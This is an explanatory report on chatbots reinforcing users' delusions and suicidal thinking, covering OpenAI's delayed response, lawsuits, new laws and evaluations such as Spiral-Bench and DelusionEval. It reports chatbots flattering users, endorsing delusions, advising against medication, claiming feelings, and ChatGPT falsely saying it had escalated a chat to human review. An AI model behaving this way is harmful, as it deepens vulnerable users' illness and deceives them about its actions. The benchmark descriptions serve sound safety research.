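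In 2023 a Belgian man died by suicide after six weeks of talking about the climate crisis with a chatbot on the app Chai. Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, also died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, alleging that its chatbot encouraged him to kill himself. She filed the lawsuit on October 22, 2024, according to Advocate's *ChatGPT will see you now*.

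These three cases involved products from three different companies, and only Chail's clearly included a delusion. An observer in 2024 could reasonably have seen them as separate problems of terrorism, suicide prevention and child safety. All three products were sold for companionship or entertainment. In December 2024, the American Psychological Association wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to warn about "entertainment" chatbots that pose as companions or therapists. ChatGPT, by contrast, was a general assistant that people mostly knew as a tool for work and homework.

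Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI staff argued in 2020 about whether to let Replika use the company's model. Some feared emotional manipulation, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content". That rule covered sexual material, but users can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot without any sexual content.

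Public discussion connected the companion-app cases with the ChatGPT cases only after the Raine suit, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described as the first of its kind against OpenAI. By September, Fortune (2025) was covering both Garcia and Adam Raine's father in one report on testimony to US senators.

### The emails and complaints of spring 2025

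In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the messages to a few senior colleagues and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, says this "got it on our radar". One such email could easily have been mistaken for ordinary praise, but Altman and his colleagues received enough of them to notice a pattern.

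In March a mother in Utah told the FTC that her son was having a "delusional breakdown" and that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his medication and telling him his parents were dangerous. She had not contacted OpenAI because she could not find a phone number. In April a user in Virginia reported going without sleep for more than 24 hours after ChatGPT's stories made them fear assassination. Another user, in Washington state, said they had asked ChatGPT whether they were hallucinating and it had assured them that they were not.

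Gizmodo published these complaints in August in *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, after a freedom of information request. It could not verify them because the FTC had removed identifying details. They were among 93 complaints about ChatGPT in a year, some of which were about cancelled subscriptions or bad advice on cleaning a washing machine. A regulator who read them as they arrived could easily have missed the connection between them.

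Other people received reports of the pattern but ignored them. *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is by someone who often discusses the psychology of language models and hears from many people frightened by their conversations with them. In every case the person had been using ChatGPT, but the writer had "kind of learned to tune it out". A commenter describes online forums full of similar material, with the same symbols and talk of "recursion". Some users who found their own chatbot's themes in strangers' posts took this as evidence that the ideas were real.

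The same writer also thinks the press coverage had "all the hallmarks of a moral panic". An estimated 122 million people use ChatGPT every day. At the rates given by the National Institute of Mental Health, about 18,000 to 122,000 of them would develop psychosis each year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and some would do so around the time they started using it. A few dozen cases therefore can't show that psychosis has become more common. ChatGPT's messages to these people were a better reason to take the cases seriously, and the writer accepts that its sycophancy was a real problem.

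### What OpenAI was looking for

In early 2025, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child sexual abuse material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries conclude that OpenAI therefore did not see how widespread the disturbing conversations were.

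They do not explain how OpenAI chose these priorities, but in all three a user is misusing the product, and the company can respond by closing the account. A man who spends ten hours a day on a theory of numbers breaks no rule. Finding him would also have meant searching private conversations for signs of mental illness, which many users would dislike. These are understandable reasons for caution, but OpenAI could still have checked how its own model was replying.

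A safety response inside the chat also didn't necessarily alert the company to a case. Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder, came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being he had met in ChatGPT. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that ChatGPT at first seemed to encourage his anger and later urged him to seek help. Police shot and killed him on April 25, 2025, when he reportedly charged at them with a knife. Rolling Stone told his story in June. Aarhus University dates that article to June 2024, well before the March emails, but the year must be 2025.

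### From the first articles to an admission

In its May article, Rolling Stone described people whose partners had come to see ChatGPT as a divine guide. One man's chatbot had called him a "spiral starchild". Futurism and The New York Times followed in June, and the Times described Eugene Torres alongside other users with very different beliefs. Readers could now compare several people who had never met, which they couldn't do when the accounts were in separate inboxes. By November 2025 the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

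Clinicians were the first to suggest the problem but among the last to document it. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025), Østergaard returned to his hypothesis after hearing from users, relatives and journalists. The journal received his editorial on July 24 and accepted it two days later. He told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain" chatbots contributed to delusions, but called his opinion "quite uninteresting" without research. He asked for case reports, interviews with patients and experiments. The first detailed case reports came later, and *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* could still claim to be one of the first to include a patient's chats.

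OpenAI began to respond publicly in June, when it told reporters that it was trying to reduce the ways ChatGPT might "unintentionally reinforce or amplify existing, negative behavior". By calling the behavior "existing", the company placed the origin of the problem in the user. Transformer, citing Futurism, notes that at least half a dozen news reports had carried the statement by July. On July 30, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), prompted by the Times's June article, compared the company's statements with its actions.

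In early August OpenAI went further, writing in a blog post that GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency" in rare instances. Psychiatric Times (2025) took this and the company's other admissions to mean that OpenAI had "finally acknowledged" harming vulnerable users. That reads a little too much into the sentence, in which OpenAI admitted only that the chatbot had missed warning signs, not that it had helped to build delusions by calling them historic discoveries.

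OpenAI staff knew more than the company's public statements suggested. In June, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, gave an internal presentation about protecting vulnerable users. Colleagues then told him about difficult experiences their relatives and friends had had. The company also had results from its study with MIT, in which the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average.

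### What Adler found in Brooks's transcript

Steven Adler had worked on safety at OpenAI for about four years before he left in late 2024. He got the full transcript from Brooks and published his analysis on Thursday, October 2, 2025, as reported in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. He ran the transcript through classifiers, programs that label each message for a particular behaviour. OpenAI had developed them for its research with MIT and released them publicly earlier that year.

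Futurism reports that the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique. The figures come from a sample of 200 messages, according to *ChatGPT Delusions*. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had been able to detect the excessive validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

Adler's result shows that the classifiers react strongly to a known spiral. To find unknown ones, OpenAI would also need to know how often the classifiers flag messages in ordinary chats. Suppose they flag 40% of messages in an ordinary conversation and 85% in a spiral. A single flag would mean little, but over 200 messages the ordinary conversation would have about 80 flags and the spiral about 170. If each message were flagged independently, an ordinary conversation would rarely get more than 100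 flags by chance.

Real conversations vary more than that. Someone who wants encouragement while training for a marathon might also get 170 flags, so a person or a second program would still have to review the flagged chats. But OpenAI could have done the flagging. It had used software to label more than 3 million conversations in its research with MIT, and measuring ChatGPT's flattery does not require diagnosing the user. It would probably have found some cases like Brooks's, but nobody has shown how many false alarms it would also have raised.

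Brooks also reported the problem several times, with excerpts from the chat and a description of the harm. Adler found that customer support sent Brooks formulaic replies, including advice on personalisation settings, and did not pass the case to the Trust & Safety team. ChatGPT told Brooks that it had marked the conversation for human review as a "high-severity incident", which it had no way to do. Adler found the claim so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether the feature now existed, and the company said it didn't. In April, a user in Pennsylvania had complained to the FTC about a similar promise, which left them waiting for human help that ChatGPT had never requested.

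OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress. It called the classifier project a valuable first step but did not commit to building the tools into its products.

### Three months or nearly four years?

The recognition lag is the time from the first known cases of a harm to its acknowledgement. Both ends are open to dispute. The table counts calendar months to OpenAI's first press statements in June 2025 and to its admission in August:

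| Starting point | Months to June 2025 | Months to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chail's break-in, 2021 | At least 42 | At least 44 |
| Østergaard's first editorial, August 2023 | 22 | 24 |
| John Jacquez's first hospital stay linked to ChatGPT, September 2024 | 9 | 11 |
| Garcia's suit against Character.AI, October 2024 | 8 | 10 |
| Emails to OpenAI's leaders, March 2025 | 3 | 5 |

The longest figure is more than fourteen times the shortest. August is the better end point, because the June statements contained no admission that anything had gone wrong with GPT-4o. OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania on October 27, another two months later. It may have known more, and earlier, than its posts show. Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them.

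Starting the count with Chail would mean treating the whole industry as one developer and blaming OpenAI for a lag that began with another company's app. Even then, someone could argue for a different first case. One commenter on the LessWrong post wants any history of the phenomenon to include Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's LaMDA model was sentient, while another considers him merely mistaken. Østergaard's editorial was a prediction and not a case, so the 24 months measure how long a published hypothesis went without a serious test.

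The March emails are the fairest starting point for judging OpenAI, since its leaders demonstrably had them. The five months from then to its admission in August 2025 were short compared with many product recalls, but Taylor's death, Torres's and Brooks's spirals and Christian Faith Madison's death all fell within them. Measuring from when a company knew also favours one that does not look for harm. If OpenAI had been looking for signs of delusion in September 2024, it might have learned of Jacquez's illness then, and the same admission would have come after eleven months instead of five.

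## What have developers, courts and lawmakers changed?

Within six months of admitting that GPT-4o had missed signs of delusion, OpenAI added break reminders and parental controls to ChatGPT, retrained the model with clinicians' help and withdrew GPT-4o. Other developers and several governments also acted. Most of the new measures apply only when a user mentions suicide or is under 18, so few would have applied to Allan Brooks, an adult who was elated for most of his spiral. By December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco. In the rulings reported so far, no court decided whether a chatbot had made anyone ill.

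### OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT

| Date | Change | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Break reminders | During a long session, a message asks whether this is a good time for a break |
| September 2025 | Routing of sensitive chats | When a message suggests acute distress, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before replying, answers in place of the usual one |
| September 2025 | Parental controls | A parent who links accounts with a teenager can set quiet hours, turn off memory and receive an alert about possible self-harm |
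| October 2025 | Retraining | ChatGPT recognises distress more often and avoids affirming beliefs that have no basis in reality |
| January 2026 | Age prediction | Software estimates which users are under 18 and gives them the teenage settings |
| February 2026 | Retirement of GPT-4o | Users can no longer choose the model in ChatGPT |

Break reminders depend on the length of a single session. Brooks, who spent very long days on ChatGPT, would probably have seen many. But the heaviest user in Moore and colleagues' logs had hundreds of separate conversations, and someone who chats for 40 minutes every evening may never see a reminder. Reminders also don't address the user's delusional belief. The user can take a break and return to the same conversation, with the chatbot's praise for the theory still in the context.

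OpenAI's routing system looks for signs of distress and sends those chats to reasoning models. OpenAI says it chose these models because they follow its safety guidelines more consistently. A man who is sure he has broken the world's encryption may show no distress, so the system could miss him for weeks. Some users also complained that ChatGPT had moved them from GPT-4o to another model without telling them.

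Of the six people in the best-known cases, only Adam Raine was a minor. An alert might have reached his parents if they had linked their accounts with his. Bloomberg Government reports that OpenAI published its plans for better safeguards, including easier access to emergency services, on the day his parents sued.

### What OpenAI says the retraining achieved

More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with the October retraining, for example by writing model answers and rating ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI reported the results in the same post as its estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania. All the figures are its own. It counted "undesired" replies, which did not fully comply with its guidelines, in three ways:

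| Subject | Fall in undesired replies in real use (OpenAI's estimate) | Fall compared with GPT-4o (clinicians' ratings) | Acceptable replies in automated tests, earlier GPT-5 and retrained GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the automated tests, so the 27% doesn't mean that the earlier GPT-5 failed in most real chats about delusions. On these tests, undesired replies about psychosis and mania fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. The clinicians rated about 1,800 replies across the three subjects and found only 39% fewer undesired replies from the retrained model than from GPT-4o.

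The automated tests compared the retrained model with an earlier GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the more sycophantic of the two older models, so the clinicians should have found the larger improvement, but they found the smaller one. Perhaps they judged more strictly than the automated grader. They also agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies, so what counts as a good reply is open to argument.

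OpenAI also claimed more than 95% reliability in long conversations, but that figure covers self-harm and suicide, not delusions. All these figures describe ChatGPT's replies, so they can't show whether fewer users became deluded. Measuring that would require following the users.

The company said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future releases, a change that could outlast any single model. The tests will make a difference only if a bad score can delay a release.

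### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, some because they felt they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. It withdrew GPT-4o from the consumer app for good on February 13, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

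OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, but with 800 million weekly users, that could be several hundred thousand people. Some of them campaigned online and signed petitions to keep it. Users in the chat logs Moore and colleagues studied had often feared such a loss. People strongly attached to GPT-4o were probably among those most at risk from it and among those most hurt by its removal.

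Retiring the model was OpenAI's broadest measure because it applied to every user, whatever their age or state of mind. It came six months after the company's admission. It removed only one model, and the conditions for a spiral remain in other chatbots.

### Anthropic, Google and Character.AI

By August 2025 Anthropic had added a passage on mental health to Claude's standing instructions. If a user seems to show signs of mania or psychosis without realising it, Claude should avoid reinforcing the related beliefs and share its concerns openly. Unlike a crisis message, this rule applies to users who are happy with their delusions. Claude still has to notice the signs, which is harder when a belief develops gradually.

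Anthropic published its own test results in December 2025. In an automated audit, its newer models scored 70% to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. In tests about suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 56% of longer conversations. Its successor, Opus 4.5, scored 98.6% and 86%. Single-message tests alone would have shown almost no difference between the two models. The longer conversations may also have been harder in other ways, so length alone might not explain their lower scores.

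Google announced changes to Gemini in April 2026, a month after Jonathan Gavalas's father sued the company. Gemini now offers a one-touch option to contact a crisis line, and the option stays visible for the rest of the conversation. Google also said it had trained Gemini not to agree with false beliefs. The crisis line addresses part of the Gavalas complaint, but the complaint also alleges a delusion that lasted for weeks, which only the training would affect.

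Character.AI made the most drastic change. In November 2025, it banned minors from open-ended chats with its characters, according to *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026). A ban protects minors no matter how slowly a harm develops, provided the company can tell who is a minor, but it does not protect adults. Kentucky still sued the company in early 2026 over what the state called psychologically manipulative interactions with minors.

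### From seven lawsuits to 33

In November 2025, about ten weeks after Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against the company. They sued on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, according to Fortune (2025). The suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

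The plaintiffs then asked the courts to handle all eight cases together. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, counts five wrongful-death claims among the eight. Four of those also allege that OpenAI broke California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The other three cases, including Brooks's, concern people who survived.

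On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate the state cases against OpenAI, over one plaintiffs' lawyer's objection. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, although most other accounts give 12. The written order, Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), put the cases on hold until a trial judge took over. In a coordinated proceeding, one judge manages the exchange of evidence and the legal questions that the cases share. This saves the plaintiffs from fighting separately for the same internal OpenAI documents, but coordination is not a ruling on whether their claims are valid.

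By July 24, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft faced about two dozen suits. Plaintiffs' lawyers told the court at a hearing that the number could soon reach 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In early August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, published by The San Francisco Focal on December 1, 2026, put the number of suits at 33.

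Tech Justice Law (2026) brought three of the newer suits in October. It alleges that Mariah Hill and Garrett Works each developed "AI-induced psychosis" after ChatGPT manipulated them for several months. The third suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. The Hill and Works cases directly test whether the law covers harm that develops gradually, because both plaintiffs are alive and attribute their illness to the whole course of their conversations.

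The growing number of lawsuits doesn't show that chatbots are becoming more dangerous. Lawyers now advertise for clients with such cases, and many of the events behind the lawsuits happened in 2025 or earlier.

### Early rulings

The courts have so far ruled mostly on procedure. On April 13, 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate. OpenAI had argued that the suit duplicated the state case over his mother's death. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the judge's reasoning that the two cases involve different questions. A court could find that ChatGPT's replies contributed to Soelberg's suicide but not to the killing of his mother, or the reverse.

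On the same day, a state judge, Harold Kahn, ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account blocked until at least May 6. His former girlfriend had sued, alleging that ChatGPT fuelled his delusions about her and that he used it to harass her. He had recently left a mental health facility, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The temporary order was meant to protect one person and was not a finding against OpenAI, but it interrupted an alleged delusional spiral, which damages awarded years later can't do.

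Some plaintiffs want courts to order changes to the product. Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder and sued in July 2026, is asking for an order requiring ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm automatically. He also wants OpenAI to stop marketing its products without safety disclosures, Reuters reports. In his own case, ChatGPT would have ended the conversation only after allegedly endorsing his delusion for weeks.

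In the older litigation against Character.AI, Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, won an early ruling that let her claims continue. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI argues in the coordinated cases that ChatGPT is a service, and product liability law generally covers only products. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff has to show that a defective design caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If ChatGPT is a service, the plaintiffs would have to rely on claims such as negligence. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that OpenAI made a similar argument to a Florida court in October 2026.

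Lawyers disagree about whether the court in Garcia's case decided that the chatbot is a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) states that the court treated it as one because her claims concerned specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which takes the defence side, states that the question remained open. A federal trial court in Florida issued the ruling early in the case, so it does not bind the judge in San Francisco either way.

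Two other defences rest on free speech and on Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230 fits chatbots poorly because the model produces the text itself, and this defence is unlikely to succeed, according to National Law Review. On free speech, the judge in Garcia's case said only that she was not prepared to call a chatbot's output protected speech at that stage. Frances and colleagues overstate this when they write that she ruled the output is not speech at all.

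Causation may be the hardest issue for plaintiffs who became deluded. Frances and colleagues expect companies to argue that heavy use was a symptom of an illness that arose independently. Researchers have not ruled out that explanation even for well-documented patients. In its answer in Raine's case, OpenAI blamed his death at least partly on his "misuse" of ChatGPT, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The misuse argument works better against someone who evaded warnings than against Brooks, who kept asking for reality checks.

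Survivors may also have trouble showing an injury that product liability law covers. Mondaq describes a gambling case in which a federal judge dismissed addiction claims because New York's product liability law requires a physical injury. The harms Brooks alleges are not physical. California courts are not bound by New York law, but the case shows how a court could accept that a design is harmful and still reject a claim from someone who lost his job and marriage because of a delusion.

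OpenAI argues in suits over a mass shooting in Canada that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a credible threat (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). A ruling on that duty could affect cases like Soelberg's, in which someone other than the user died first.

Outside court, an OpenAI spokesperson responded to the parents of Bowen Wan by pointing out that the company has discontinued GPT-4o. Wan had epilepsy and died after the model allegedly planned her withdrawal from her medication over 25 days. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI could have set a hard limit on prescription advice that users could not override, as its published rules already did for copyright. OpenAI's response is also weaker in Habib's case, because he died more than two months after GPT-4o left the consumer app.

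### The states' lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. The eight October complaints contain large identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, including by encouraging paranoia and delusions. They also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to make users dependent.

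*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) explains that the states rely largely on consumer protection law. This approach could let them avoid much of the argument about causation. A state that sues over misleading safety claims generally has to prove what the company said and that it was misleading, but not that ChatGPT made a particular person psychotic. Internal test results and staff warnings would be strong evidence, if the states obtain them.

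The suits cover much more than delusions, including children's data, poor tax advice and, in Iowa, OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A state could win or settle mainly on children's data without changing how chatbots respond to deluded adults.

### New laws and regulators' demands

| Date | Measure | Main content | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Illinois's law on AI therapy | Nobody may offer therapy by AI without a licensed professional; fines of up to $10,000 per violation | Therapy, for users of any age |
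| September 2025 | Inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Seven companies must explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots | Mainly children and teenagers |
| December 2025 | Letter from 42 attorneys general | Asks AI companies for outside audits, safety tests and warnings to users about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" | Delusions at any age, but not binding |
| January 2026 | California's SB 243 takes effect | Operators of companion chatbots need a procedure for suicidal messages; known minors get a break reminder at least every three hours | Crisis messages at any age; long sessions for minors only |
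| July 2026 | China's rules on human-like AI services take effect | The December 2025 draft included reminders after two hours and checks for emotional dependence | Long sessions and dependence, as well as crises |

Illinois's law is of limited use against delusional spirals because most people in the reported cases, including Brooks, who asked about pi, had not gone to a chatbot for therapy. A general assistant can also advise a troubled user without being marketed as therapy. A Californian plaintiff is testing whether such advice is lawful in his own state. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports his allegation that ChatGPT unlawfully advised him on treatment for his mental health.

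SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, so it allows for bonds that develop gradually. Its duties are narrower. Companies must tell adults that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and refer them to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. Neither requirement would have shown Brooks that his mathematics was wrong. But the law also lets people sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that injures them, which gives companies a reason to comply.

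The FTC's inquiry requires companies to provide information, including how they look for harm before and after release, but does not require them to change anything. The attorneys general addressed the problem more directly by asking companies to notify users who had been exposed to harmful sycophantic or delusional replies, much as companies notify customers after a data breach. A user three weeks into a spiral might dismiss such a notice as part of a conspiracy, but his family might take it seriously.

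China's draft was the most ambitious of these measures for harm that builds over months. It required providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they had become, to step in when they found extreme emotions or addiction, and to have a human take over a conversation if a user explicitly spoke of suicide. Such checks have the same problems with privacy and false alarms as any other search for users in distress. Even an accurate measure of dependence would miss a user like Eugene Torres, whose delusion took hold within about a week.

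## Do current models still reinforce delusions in long conversations?

Some models still reinforce delusions. In tests by outside researchers, the best models of early 2026 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o, but Grok 4.20 endorsed them in 62% of its replies to conversations chosen for their delusional content. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported large improvements in their own tests. The independent results depend considerably on how researchers set up the conversation.

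### Simulated users and replayed transcripts

In a simulation, another language model or a researcher plays the user and talks to the chatbot. In a replay, researchers cut off a saved conversation after one of the user's messages and have a different model write the next reply.

A simulated conversation can develop because each reply affects what the simulated user writes next, but the simulated user is also the method's weak point. Hua (2025), in *AI Induced Psychosis*, describes one simulated user as curious and overeager until it "eventually starts ranting about delusional beliefs". A real person who is slowly talking himself into a theory may be much harder to spot. The simulated user also has no real belief for the chatbot to strengthen.

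A test that replays old transcripts to a new model can use the words of people who really became deluded, but those people can't respond to the new model. If the new model explains that a user's theory is wrong, the next message still comes from the old transcript, in which the chatbot had just praised the theory. With the new model, the conversation might also never have gotten that far.

The character Hua describes comes from Spiral-Bench, which Sam Paech released in August 2025. The benchmark runs 20-turn conversations from 30 opening prompts, and GPT-5 scores each reply for behaviours such as pushback, flattery and delusion reinforcement. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reports an overall safety score of 22.4 out of 100 for DeepSeek-R1-0528, which at one point told the user to lick a battery, and scores above 86 for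 GPT-5 and o3.

A month later, Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) published another simulated test in *The Psychogenic Machine*. The simulated user first voices delusional ideas in turns 4 to 6 and holds them firmly by turns 7 to 9, while withdrawing from other people. Many models confirmed the delusions. Both tests found large differences between models, but they simulated a change that can take weeks in a conversation of about an hour.

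### How DelusionEval works

*DelusionEval* is a replay test that Moore and colleagues built from the chat logs of 18 of the 19 users in their earlier study. It covers 16 of the chatbot behaviours they had looked for in that study. They cut the logs into stretches of up to 20 messages and used software to find stretches in which a behaviour was frequent and the conversation made sense on its own. Eight researchers then checked these by hand and kept up to 50 for each behaviour. This left 589 different stretches. Some are used for more than one behaviour, so there are 677 test cases, with 12,591 messages in total.

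The researchers give the model under test a conversation history up to the user's first message, score its reply, and discard it. They then give the model the original conversation up to the user's second message, including the original chatbot's reply, and continue this way to the end of the history.

As in the earlier study, an LLM judge rates each reply from 0 to 10, this time GPT-5.1. The score for a behaviour *a* is:

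Sₐ = (number of replies rated at or above τₐ) / (number of replies scored)

Here τₐ is the cut-off for that behaviour (5, 7 or 9). Both counts include all the histories for the behaviour, so a history with ten user messages counts twice as much as one with five. If a model wrote 500 replies and 60 of them reached the cut-off for endorsing a delusion, its score would be 12%. On messages that people had also labelled, GPT-5.1 agreed with the human majority 79.8% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.509). That is good enough to compare models whose scores are far apart, but not to separate two that differ by one or two percentage points.

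### What the models did

The table gives the share of replies that showed each behaviour. For the last column, a higher figure is better.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 35.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o (rerun) | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
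| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 40.8% | 47.7% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 10.7% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2% | 32.6% | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 58.2% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 5.7% |
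| Qwen3.5-397B (low reasoning) | 19.4% | 26.7% | 28.1% | 14.0% |

Moore and colleagues also combine four behaviours into a "delusional" category: endorsing a delusion, misrepresenting sentience, misrepresenting the chatbot's abilities and metaphysical themes. GPT-4o scored 50.3% in this category and GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%. The combined score understates the drop in outright endorsement, from 36.7% for GPT-4o to 1.2% for GPT-5.4. Most of GPT-5.4's score comes from metaphysical themes, which appeared in 41.1% of its replies to the relevant histories, and a chatbot can presumably talk about souls or other dimensions without telling a user that his belief is true.

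Newer models were not always better. GPT-4 Turbo, the oldest OpenAI model tested, scored 32.3% in the delusional category, well below its successors GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Larger models were not always better either. GPT-5.4 mini scored 11.2%, compared with 15.6% for the full model and 18.0% for the smaller GPT-5.4 nano. In one conversation history, a user reminded the chatbot of a promise to make it feel things. GPT-5.4 mini answered that it had no feelings in the human sense, while the full GPT-5.4 wrote, "You made me feel what it means to be the one who is reset."

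The small Qwen model rarely endorsed delusions, but it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of its replies, the worst result in the table. Reading the delusion column alone can therefore be misleading. A model can score well there because it says little that is relevant, which doesn't help a user in crisis.

Extra reasoning before each reply made little difference. With GPT-5.4 on its high setting, the delusional score fell by 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. One possible reason appears in the large Qwen model's working notes from a conversation with a user who wanted to travel the world telling people about the chatbot's "inception". The notes acknowledged that the model should not claim to be sentient, but treated the exchange as creative writing in which it was "alive" through her love. The reply then called her plan the mission it was born for. The extra reasoning had justified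 playing along, although nothing in the excerpt indicates that the user thought it was fiction.

OpenAI supported the research through a grant programme on mental health and AI, and Google through an academic programme. Google's Gemini models did rather badly, so the funding did not obviously bias the results in the sponsors' favour. A more specific concern is that GPT-5.1, which was used as the judge, may score replies from closely related OpenAI models too generously. Moore and colleagues offer the anonymised histories to people who accept their conditions, so other researchers could repeat the scoring with a different judge.

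### Why the rerun GPT-4o looked better than the transcripts

GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of the original replies, but when the researchers reran it on the same histories, its delusional score was 50.3% instead of 86.2%. This drop does not prove that OpenAI had quietly repaired the model.

The main reason is how the researchers chose the histories. They looked for stretches in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, and a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a chatbot endorses a delusion in half of its replies to a certain kind of message. If researchers keep only the conversations in which it did, all of the original replies will endorse the delusion. Only about half of new replies to the same messages will, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

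For the replay, Moore and colleagues also did not have ChatGPT's standing instructions or the notes from its memory feature, and they may have used a different version of GPT-4o from the one in the original conversations. They therefore warn that their test may underestimate how often real products reinforce delusions.

The fair comparison for a new model is therefore the rerun GPT-4o, not the original transcripts. Even Grok 4.20 improved on the original transcripts by 16 points in the delusional category, but it did worse than the rerun GPT-4o.

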